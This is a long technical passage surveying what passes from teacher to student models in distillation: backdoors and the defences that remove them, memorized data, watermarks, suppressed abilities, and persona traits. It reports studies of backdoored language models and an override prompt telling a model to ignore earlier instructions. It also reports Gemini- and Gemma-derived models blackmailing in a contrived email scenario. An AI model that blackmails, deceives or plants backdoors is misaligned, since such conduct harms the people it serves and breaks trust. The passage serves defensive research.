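Some attackers design backdoors specifically for distillation. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) prepares teachers using a stand-in student and reports average attack success rates in the real students of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on traffic signs.

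Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, created a backdoor that hardly shows in the teacher. Their ResNet-50 teacher assigned only 1.5% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class. Its students, distilled using only clean images, assigned 77% to 99.9% to that class, depending on their architecture and the distillation method. On 50 classes from ImageNet, the backdoor's success rate in the students ranged from 53% to 92%.

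How much of this is inheritance is debatable. *BackWeak* (2025) argues that many attacks that rely on a stand-in student use triggers strong enough to fool a clean model, which would make them adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues' trigger may have the same problem, because they first optimized it against a clean teacher and a clean student. When they used a plain white patch instead, the attack's success rate in the students was at most 2.1%. They do report 0% success for students of a clean teacher, which would answer the objection if they tested those students with the optimized trigger.

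*BackWeak* also concludes that genuine backdoors rarely pass through distillation reliably, and that those that do are vulnerable to methods for cleaning a model.

### Neural Attention Distillation

A backdoor is hardest to remove when the student starts from poisoned weights, because training on clean data does little to change the weights that respond to the trigger. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Llama 3 with LoRA on clean film reviews. The trigger, a rare string of letters, still produced the attacker's label 99.8% of the time.

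Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use distillation to remove backdoors from image classifiers. They fine-tune a copy of the poisoned network on a small set of clean images, which weakens the backdoor but often leaves part of it. They then use the copy as a fixed teacher and the original network as the student. They train the student on the same images to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image a network responds most strongly.

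Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of activations $F_i$. The attention map adds up their squares:

$$A(F) = \sum_i |F_i|^2$$

In a poisoned network, the map for a triggered image peaks at the trigger. The loss combines the usual penalty for wrong labels with the distance between the teacher's and student's maps at three depths $l$, after scaling each map to length 1:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|}\right\|$$

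Li and colleagues suggest that summing the channels lets training adjust backdoor neurons even when clean images do not activate them. But the gradient of a squared activation is zero when the activation is zero, so summing can only help with neurons that clean images activate at least slightly.

With 5% of the training images (2,500 for CIFAR-10), the full method reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The most persistent backdoor still worked 19.6% of the time. Fine-tuning alone on the same images left an average success rate of 37.4% and lowered accuracy slightly more. With 1% of the images, the full method left an average success rate of 35.9% and lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. With 20%, the backdoors almost disappeared.

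A developer may get worse results than these in practice, because Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure which value works best. Li and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ until accuracy on clean images drops below an acceptable level. Training must also stop after a few epochs, or the student may start to copy what remains of the teacher's backdoor.

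*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that Neural Attention Distillation left newer attacks with a non-negligible success rate and lowered accuracy. The paper's alternative also matches the relationships between attention maps. Against six recent attacks, it reduced the success rate by up to 94.85% compared with Neural Attention Distillation and improved accuracy by up to 3.23%.

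### Cleaning a large language model with a small one

Zhao and colleagues use a small clean teacher to remove the backdoor from a large poisoned student. They fine-tune all 110 million parameters of BERT, the teacher, on clean examples of the task. They then use LoRA to train the poisoned model, which has 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the same examples. The training loss is lower when the student predicts the correct labels, when its probabilities agree with BERT's, and when its final internal features are similar to BERT's.

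The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. One task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, and the other was to sort news by topic.

| Trigger | Reviews, LoRA only | Reviews, with teacher | News, LoRA only | News, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letters | 97.5 | 5.2 | 93.4 | 7.7 |
| Fixed sentence | 91.1 | 10.2 | 93.9 | 16.6 |
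| Sentence structure | 19.8 | 15.7 | 89.2 | 33.6 |

Average accuracy ranged from 0.2 points higher to 1.9 points lower than with LoRA alone. The method worked least well when the trigger was a grammatical structure, and that attack still succeeded 46.8% of the time in Vicuna on the news task. The method also needs more clean data than image cleaning did, using 8,000 labelled examples for the news task.

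Most of the benefit came from matching internal features. In Llama 3, with the fixed sentence as the trigger, the attack still succeeded 84.3% of the time after training on labels and BERT's probabilities, but only 5.4% of the time after training on labels and BERT's features. The linear argument would predict this, since a poisoned model already answers clean reviews well and can match the teacher's outputs without losing its backdoor.

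### Cleaning without clean data

Hong and colleagues' defence for data-free distillation needs no clean data. A network recognizes an ordinary object from many channels together, while a backdoor typically depends on only a few. The defence therefore shuffles the channels in the teacher's last layers, which usually changes the teacher's prediction for an ordinary image but often not for one containing the trigger. If the shuffled and original teachers make the same prediction for a training image, the defence treats it as suspicious and either discourages the generator from making such images or gives them less weight.

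If no shuffle works well enough, or if shuffling reduces accuracy too much, they add a step late in training. They search for a single alteration that changes the student's outputs on as many images as possible, then train the student to ignore it. This can remove a backdoor the student has already learned, if the trigger is strong enough for the search to find.

Across the ten triggers, the defence lowered the average attack success rate from 48% to 10%, but it also lowered accuracy by about six points. The 3×3 square remained the most successful trigger, at 33.3%, and accuracy fell by 9.2 points in that case. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) proposes another defence that acts during distillation.

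If developers have clean data, ordinary distillation into a fresh student removes most backdoors without any special defence. But the student can be much less accurate than its teacher. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, students trained on 10,000 clean images were about 75% accurate, compared with 93% for their teachers.

### What testing the student can establish

A developer who didn't train the teacher can measure the student's accuracy and its response to any trigger they think of, but they can't show that it has no backdoor. If 3,000 ordinary prompts produce no harmful answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below about 0.1%. That bound doesn't apply to prompts with a string that none of the 3,000 contained. Trying every possible string soon becomes impractical, because there are 100,000 five-digit strings but more than two billion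 six-character strings of lower-case letters and digits.

A test can miss a backdoor even when the trigger is known. Mansurov and colleagues initially counted only responses that contained the exact refusal sentence from the teacher's training. By that measure, the backdoor had a success rate of 0% in every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts in its own words. They then used a language model to judge whether each response was a refusal instead, and it agreed with human labels in 49 of 50 cases.

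Tests must also compare the trigger with other strings, because a student that refuses after any unusual ending has not copied the teacher's backdoor precisely. *Inherited or Learned?* tests each prompt with the exact trigger, with six other strings of the same length, and with nothing added. Showing that the behavior came from the teacher would require a control student distilled from a clean version of the teacher, which a developer who downloaded the model is unlikely to have.

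Testing the teacher is not enough, because a backdoor can be dormant there and become active in the student. Neural Cleanse, a standard detector, looks for a class that a network can be made to choose with unusually small input changes. On three teachers with Chen and colleagues' dormant backdoor, it found nothing in two and flagged two wrong classes in the third. Chen and colleagues advise developers to test every student, even when its teacher has passed.

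A developer with clean data can also apply a removal method without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. When Zhao and colleagues used their method on three clean models, average accuracy was 0.12 points higher than with LoRA alone.

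## Memorised data, watermarks and removed abilities

Backdoors are one of several things that can be hidden in a model. Models also memorise individual training examples, which may be private, and they often keep abilities that developers have trained them to stop using. Developers would usually prefer that a student inherit neither. A teacher's owner may, however, want students to inherit a hidden watermark, because it would be evidence of copying.

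### Memorized examples the student never saw

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025), Behrens and Zdeborová gave teachers data with nothing to learn except the individual examples. One teacher, a small network, memorized points on a plane, each randomly assigned one of three labels. A student then trained on 60% of the points and was tested on the other 40%. It labeled about 30% of those correctly when trained on the plain labels, roughly what guessing would give, and about 50% when trained on the teacher's soft labels.

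The information leaks because the teacher stores all its examples in the same weights. Fitting one example changes the teacher's outputs on others, so the soft labels the student sees also depend on examples it never sees.

As the linear example in the robustness section showed, a student that sees enough of a linear teacher's scores can work out all of the teacher's weights. If a teacher with two classes, $d$ features and no constant term has memorized $n$ examples, and the student sees a share $\rho$ of them, this happens once

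$$\rho n \ge d$$

With 1,600 features and about 2,000 random examples, a student trained on the teacher's scores for four fifths of the examples got at least 99% of the remaining 400 or so right. With fewer scores, it did worse but still beat chance. A linear teacher with $d$ features can memorize only about $2d$ random examples, so the student must see at least half of them to recover them all. With more classes, each soft label contains more numbers, so the student needs fewer examples relative to what the teacher can memorize.

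Temperature controls how much memorised data leaks to the student, and the leak stops near zero, where soft labels become hard labels. Behrens and Zdeborová also trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, a task that models memorise before they learn the rule. At a temperature of 10, students of a teacher that had only memorised its sums could recover sums from the teacher's training set that were held out from their own, in some cases all of them. They did no better than the teacher on sums that neither had seen. At a temperature of 0.1, the students depended much less on the teacher, and with enough data they learned the rule that it had not.

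Setting even the smallest entries in the soft labels to zero reduced students' accuracy on held-out examples. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that keeping only the largest entries, as developers often do to save storage, may block this kind of leak.

The experiment closest to a realistic language model used GPT-2. The teacher learned to assign 6,000 random number sequences to 1,000 random classes. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively, where guessing would give 0.1%. The teacher and students all started from pretrained GPT-2, which may have helped, and the experiment did not include a student with a different starting point for comparison.

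### Does distillation protect private data?

Some developers use distillation to protect privacy, reasoning that a student can't reveal the teacher's data if it never sees it. Researchers test this with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in the training set. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained many teachers with and without a given example, distilled a student from each, and recorded how the students' outputs differed. They could then judge from a new student's outputs whether its teacher had been trained on that example.

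Distillation lowered the attack's average success, but it barely protected some examples. For 5% of the teacher's CIFAR-10 images, the attack's accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points. In one case, the attack determined with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, using only predictions for ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds, but the others had similar red hues, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

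Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) report in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* that attacks on language models are about equally accurate overall for teachers and students, but identify true members more easily in students. The attacks also misclassify more non-members in students, so part of the difference may be that they classify more examples as members.

Reciting a training text word for word is a much stricter test. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 50 exactly. The table shows the percentage of web passages each model memorized.

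| Model family | Teacher | Student | Non-distilled small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-2 | 8.90 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Although the students trained on the same passages as their teachers, they memorized less than half as much as models of the same size trained without a teacher. In the Pythia family, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the model trained without a teacher had not, and the student inherited 18 of them. Students that learned from text written by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many such passages as students that matched its probabilities. Dankers and Raunak (2025), cited by Borkar and colleagues, found that students in machine translation typically do inherit their teacher's memorization.

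The studies also disagree about the effect of temperature. Borkar and colleagues found that raising it reduced recitation, but Jagielski and colleagues found that lowering it from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of the teacher's training examples that their attack identified by a factor of about four, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Recitation and membership inference probably depend on different parts of the soft labels. To recite a text, the student must rank the right token first 50 times in a row, and the flatter labels produced by a high temperature make that less likely. Membership inference can use small shifts in the probabilities of unlikely answers, which a high temperature makes easier for the student to learn. A student that cannot recite a text may therefore still reveal that its teacher trained on it.

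### Watermarks that pass to the student

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. In one common scheme, the key and the last few tokens select a random fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as "green", and the model raises the logits of green tokens before choosing the next one. Readers don't notice the pattern because the green list changes with the context, but a detector with the key can recreate each list and count the green tokens.

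Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, asked whether a student trained on such text favours green tokens as well. They call a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in the student. If the student never trained on marked text, each of $N$ scored tokens is green with probability $\gamma$, and the chance of at least $S$ green tokens is

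$$p = \sum_{s=S}^{N} \binom{N}{s}\,\gamma^s(1-\gamma)^{N-s}$$

A very small $p$ is evidence of training on the teacher's text. Suppose $\gamma$ is 25% and a student picks green tokens 27% of the time. Among 100 tokens, that is 27 instead of 25, which could easily happen by chance. Among 10,000, it is 2,700 instead of 2,500, and the probability of that by chance is about two in a million. The trace in a student is faint, so the test needs far more text than ordinary watermark detection.

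The formula assumes that the tokens are independent. This assumption fails if the same phrase repeats or the student copies marked text from its prompt. Sander and colleagues therefore score each combination of context and token only once and skip contexts that appear in the prompt. Without these rules, the test on a student's written answers gave an average $p$ below $10^{-30}$ for models that had never trained on marked text. With them, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give.

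In the main experiment, Llama-2 wrote 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, and the student was Llama-1, which had different training data. If the owner can run the student, the most sensitive test feeds it watermarked text and checks which token it predicts at each position. This gave $p$ below $10^{-5}$ when 5% of the student's fine-tuning data was watermarked, even though the owner did not know which texts the student had trained on. An owner who could see only the student's written answers needed a share of about 10%. An owner who had kept the texts could detect a share of 1% with either kind of access. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses the same approach to check whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions.

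The student has to learn the green list for each context separately, because the list for one context doesn't help it predict the list for another. The trace is therefore weaker when the list depends on more preceding tokens, since each combination appears less often in training. With all the training data watermarked, the typical $p$ from written answers rose from about $10^{-44}$ for one preceding token to $10^{-10}$ for two and 0.04 for four. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace but did not erase it. In one test, $p$ rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$.

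Newer watermarks leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged on average. In the Gumbel-max scheme, the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the highest

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is its ordinary probability. Over many keys, each token still comes up with probability $p_v$. But for any one key, the same context always leads to the same choice. If the teacher is evenly split between "grey" and "overcast", a student may see only "grey" after a certain phrase and learn a preference that the teacher does not have. Since the mark comes from how the teacher's text was sampled, a student that trained on the teacher's original soft labels would not receive it.

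Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, found that three watermarks of this kind passed from a 14-billion-parameter teacher to 3-billion-parameter students, each trained on about 2,000 to 2,400 of the teacher's mathematical solutions. The students improved by 11 to 15 percentage points on school mathematics, as did a control student trained on the unmarked teacher's solutions, so the watermarks did not clearly reduce the improvement. One of the three was SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announces a version of SynthID for new Claude models and says the mark is sparser in code and factual passages, where the model has less freedom in what to write.

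The *TextSeal* test requires access to the student's predictions, which a model owner who suspects copying rarely has. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the suspect's written answers. It computes how a small, unrelated model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely, and does the same for teacher text watermarked with the real key and with many decoy keys. After removing the changes that answers from unwatermarked models also produce, it checks whether the changes for the suspect's answers match those for the real key better than those for the decoys.

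At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this detected 79% of distilled students when the mark used the shortest of the three contexts tested and 45% when it used the longest. Counting favoured tokens detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Detection still worked after quantization, pruning and reinforcement learning. Continued training on unmarked text could weaken it, although the trace remained easy to find in the student's weights.

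A teacher can pass on a mark even if it only scores the student's answers. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student trained on such scores acquired a detectable preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. Continued training weakened the mark but left it detectable, and targeted removal weakened it more.

### An ability that stays behind

Unlearning methods try to remove an ability from a model, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, without retraining the model from scratch. They usually only suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that this would happen even if the suppression were perfect.

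They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then distilled the oracle into two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, until both gave almost exactly the oracle's outputs in both languages. To test whether any Korean remained, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean text for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and took the best result across the learning rates at each point in training. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. They found the same pattern in models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

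As the two students' outputs were nearly identical, the difference must come from their starting weights. Memorized labels and watermarks reach a student because the teacher's outputs contain traces of them. The oracle's outputs contained no Korean, so the ability could survive only in weights that already held it, which random weights did not. For the same reason, training a poisoned model on clean outputs often leaves its backdoor in place. A shared starting point can also make a student more like its teacher in ways that are not visible in the data, as a later experiment with digits shows.

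A developer has no oracle, but can approximate one with ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues used three methods, the simplest of which minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$$

and so makes the model worse at the unwanted task while keeping it good at the rest. Another makes the model's predictions on the unwanted task as uniform as possible. They then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized student on unlabelled training data. These students relearned the ability much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model retrained without the unwanted data.

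The suppression has to be thorough. One method left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and the first method's student relearned these skills more easily. Students can recover so much from small entries in soft labels that a teacher's low accuracy alone may not show that its outputs are free of the ability.

### Buying robustness with compute

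Distilling into random weights costs almost as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before repairing it by distillation. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ is its scale and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a small random amount. The undamaged suppressed model serves as the teacher, and training stops once the student regains 95% of its performance on the tasks to keep, or after one pass through the data. Lee and colleagues measure robustness on a scale from the suppressed model to the retrained one:

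$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{retrained}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

$P$ is performance on the unwanted task after the relearning attack, so 0 means no improvement over unlearning alone and 1 means as resistant as retraining. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute used, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining with perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

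The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B. UNDO with $\alpha=0.25$ made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.9% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't repaired enough, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the original training used.

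*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the distance unlearning moves a model's weights poorly predicts how well the model resists relearning, because random damage moves them too. A better predictor is whether the changes concentrate on weights that matter for the unwanted ability and spare the others. UNDO, by contrast, damages all weights alike and relies on distillation to restore the useful ones.

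Relearning is also a harder test than prompting. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher is an ordinary model with an instruction to withhold what it knows about Harry Potter. Telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised its score on 500 questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the 40.0 of the model without the instruction. The same prompt raised the score of a student distilled from it only from 6.0 to 7.3. The student does not depend on an instruction that a user can cancel, but this test does not show whether the knowledge is gone from its weights or would return after a few steps of fine-tuning.

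## Persona and habits: what Gemini's students picked up

Even without a watermark, a chat model's ordinary writing can identify it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognize which of five chatbots had written an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time. When the words of each answer were shuffled, a classifier was still right 88.9% of the time, so much of the difference between the models lies in which words they use.

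Students pick up this style. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) finds that students reproduce their own teacher's sentence patterns, even after formatting markers are removed.

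Students can also take on a teacher's name and, in experiments at Google DeepMind, its doubts about the date and its willingness to blackmail.

### Copied style and copied names

In 2023, many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported near parity with the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that such students copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a LLaMA model without this training also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT matched the first in this way 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% with training. But the larger LLaMA model's score on factual questions fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.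 Human raters still judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

That result reflects the small base models and general-purpose conversations used at the time. Later students have gained skill as well as style. For example, all three student models that Tang and Yen distilled from Qwen3-32B improved on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

Some models also give another model's name as their own. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models did so in response to at least one prompt. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, asked 16 models indirect questions designed to draw out such mistakes, and the share of conversations containing a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82% across models. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, found that base models make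 this mistake more often than versions fine-tuned as assistants.

Distillation is an obvious possible explanation when a model claims to be another company's chatbot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese developers, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. But models can also learn chatbots' names from the web, and *Who do LLMs self identify as* points out that Claude itself sometimes claims to be Qwen or DeepSeek.

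*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* tests whether a student can pick up its teacher's name from answers that never mention it. The experiment used 1,000 everyday questions, answered by various chatbots or by people, and excluded examples that mentioned a model or an AI company. Before training, the base model OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers to questions about its identity. Training on the human answers raised this to 45.5%, while training on GPT-4o's raised it to 70.5%, so only 25 points of the 45-point increase came from the teacher. Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger effect. The student called itself Claude 2.8% of the time after training on human answers and 52.8% after training on Claude's.

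This probably happens because the base model's original training data included many chatbot conversations, from which it learned to associate each chatbot's style with its name. The effect was stronger in base models with more recent training data, which contains more such conversations. Rewriting Claude's answers in the style of a caveman ("Me talk place names by country") removed nearly all the effect in two of three models and more than half in the third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable.

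A student can acquire the name without the rest of the persona. In the same experiment, a large Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% for the control student. But it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time, which Claude never did. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports a similar split in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs in July 2026, but not when the test was repeated three days later. In tests of honesty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses, while Kimi did so in 11%, whether or not it was told in its instructions that it was Claude. Kimi was about as honest as Claude in these tests, but so was GPT-5.2, so Kimi's honesty is weak evidence of distillation from Claude.

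### Changing the answers but not the prompts

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, often written by another model, followed by reinforcement learning. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind compared Gemini models after SFT alone with the finished versions. Both scored similarly on tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas, so reinforcement learning seems to add little to these behaviours in Gemini.

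Deleting SFT answers that show a bad habit is often a poor way to prevent it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that filters for broad habits often did worse than deleting examples at random. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the reasons in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal update from June 2026 with preliminary results.

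The team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT and that Olmo 3, an open model, did not:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The test asks the model to summarize 800 documents dated 2026 and counts how often it expresses such doubt.
- Blackmail is measured in a contrived scenario, adapted from one by Anthropic, in which a model with access to company emails finds compromising information about someone.
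- Expressed distress is measured by repeatedly telling the model that it is wrong and rating the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

A student's trait could come from the base model, the prompts used in SFT or the answers to those prompts. To separate these, the team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and prepared four sets of answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The team trained a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each set. Since the four students had the same starting weights and prompts, each serves as a control for the others.

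Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the student of Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in the student trained on Olmo's original answers. Students trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers showed a similar contrast with Gemini's student, so the result does not depend on a peculiarity of the Olmo data. Teachers with more of either trait generally produced students with more of it, although students had less date confusion than their teachers and blackmailed more often.

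Distress behaved differently. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference.

A model must also be capable enough to notice the opportunity for blackmail. Olmo itself almost never noticed it, so its good behaviour in this test may show only a lack of skill. Lack of skill does not fully explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash. After training on Olmo's answers, it noticed the opportunity slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to act on it after noticing.

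### Deleting answers and replacing them

The team next looked for the answers responsible. Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date for 734 of the 10,000 prompts and involved role-play for 540. For each of these two groups, the team trained students on four mixtures. The answers outside the group came either all from Gemini or all from Olmo, and in each case the team either deleted the group or switched its answers to the other source.

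Deleting the date-related prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on date confusion. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's removed the confusion, even though the other 93% of the answers still came from Gemini. Conversely, Gemini's answers to the date-related prompts produced date confusion when all the other answers came from Olmo. The same pattern held for blackmail and the role-play prompts.

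It may seem odd that deletion fails if replacing so few answers is enough. A student with one weight, $w$, shows how this can happen. Suppose that prompt $i$ calls for the trait with strength $x_i$, and the student shows it to the degree $wx_i$. The teacher has a weight of 5, and a clean teacher has a weight of 0. There are 95 prompts with a strength of 0.1 and five with a strength of 1. If $t_i$ is the degree to which the training answer shows the trait, the student that minimizes squared error has

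$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i t_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

| Answers to the 5 strong prompts | Answers to the 95 weak prompts | Student's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 5.0 |
| Deleted | Teacher | 5.0 |
| Clean | Teacher | 0.8 |
| Teacher | Clean | 4.2 |
| Deleted | Clean | 0.0 |

After deletion, the weak prompts still imply a weight of 5, and no other data contradicts it. Clean answers to the strong prompts would be evidence against that weight, and they would count for more than the weak prompts because the trait would be so visible there. Real models have billions of weights and may not generalize this way, but the example reproduces the pattern in DeepMind's results. It also suggests why a filter can remove every obvious example of a habit without weakening the habit.

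The role-play prompts explain only part of the blackmail. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional scenarios, and that students inherit this tendency. But almost every group of prompts they tried affected blackmail, especially when they added a small number of Gemini's answers to the Olmo data. Blackmail increased even when they used Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts where either model had refused a request, less than 1% of the data. Date confusion was more specific, and none of the other groups affected it more than expected from the number of answers changed.

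### A replication with open models

An independent researcher later repeated much of this work with open models and shared the results in another informal report, meant mainly for others to build on. The researcher used LoRA to train the students on answers to 20,000 prompts drawn from the same kinds of data as Olmo's. In each successful case, the teacher and student came from different model families.

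In the distress experiment, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model unusually prone to distress, and the student was the base model of Qwen3.5-9B. A language model rated every training example, and the researcher deleted the 1,011 that showed any negative emotion. The student still had an average distress score of 0.68 out of 10. A stricter filter combined several rounds of rating and deleted 1,988 examples, but the score fell only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. A control student trained on answers from Llama 3.1 scored well below both figures. But the inherited distress was much milder than the teacher's, and many of the higher ratings were only 1 or 2 out of 10.

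The teacher in the blackmail experiment was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The student, Nemotron 3 Super, had already been trained as an assistant and blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before distillation. The table shows the rates after distillation, in a version of the scenario where the model's assigned goal conflicts with the company's plans.

| Treatment of the 844 role-play prompts | Blackmail rate (%) |
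|---|---|
| Kept, with Gemma's answers | 25.8 |
| Deleted | 26.2 |
| Kept, with Qwen3.5-9B's answers | 8.7 |

Again, deletion did not change the effect, while replacement removed most of it. The rate after replacement was still above the 2.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the new answers. The starting rate of 4.7% comes from the undistilled model rather than a control student, but the comparison with the new answers shows that the teacher affected the rate.

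The third experiment concerned false statements about Chinese politics. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, denied about 1% before distillation and about 35% afterwards. A filter for sensitive Chinese subjects could not have prevented this, because it flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples. The 1% figure is also from an undistilled model, so some of the increase may come from teaching a small base model to answer confidently about things it does not know.

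There was almost nothing to replace here, so the researcher wrote 660 additional prompts about China. Training on Qwen's answers to them raised the student's rate of false denials to 48%, while training on answers from Gemma 3, which was more honest on this subject, lowered it to about 5%. This is less surprising than the role-play result, because the new answers directly taught the student about the subject of the test. But it shows that a small set of good answers can outweigh thousands from a teacher with the unwanted trait.

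Blackmail did not always transfer. The Qwen3.5-9B base model trained on Gemma 4's answers blackmailed at rates of only 0% to 1%, although it understood the scenario well enough to respond to it. Llama-3.2-3B blackmailed in at most 1 of 30 runs, but nearly half of its responses broke down into gibberish, so this result is weak evidence about whether the trait can transfer. The replication did not cover date confusion, because a small test found none in any of the possible teachers. The test also found none in Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that it was too weak to detect the trait.

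### What could carry the traits

DeepMind considered seven explanations. Two of them are that the prompts cause the trait, either because they are misleading or because they never show the model how to behave in situations like those in the tests. A third is that the trait is fixed in the base model before SFT begins. None of these three can fully explain date confusion or blackmail, since changing only the answers removed both.

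Two explanations remain possible for distress. Gemini's usual SFT prompts may not teach it how to respond to repeated rejection, so it falls back on what it learned earlier, or Gemini's answers to those prompts may show frustration. The base model also seems to matter, because Olmo's own base model showed much less distress than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data. But in the replication, the teacher could matter too, at least when Gemma taught Qwen.

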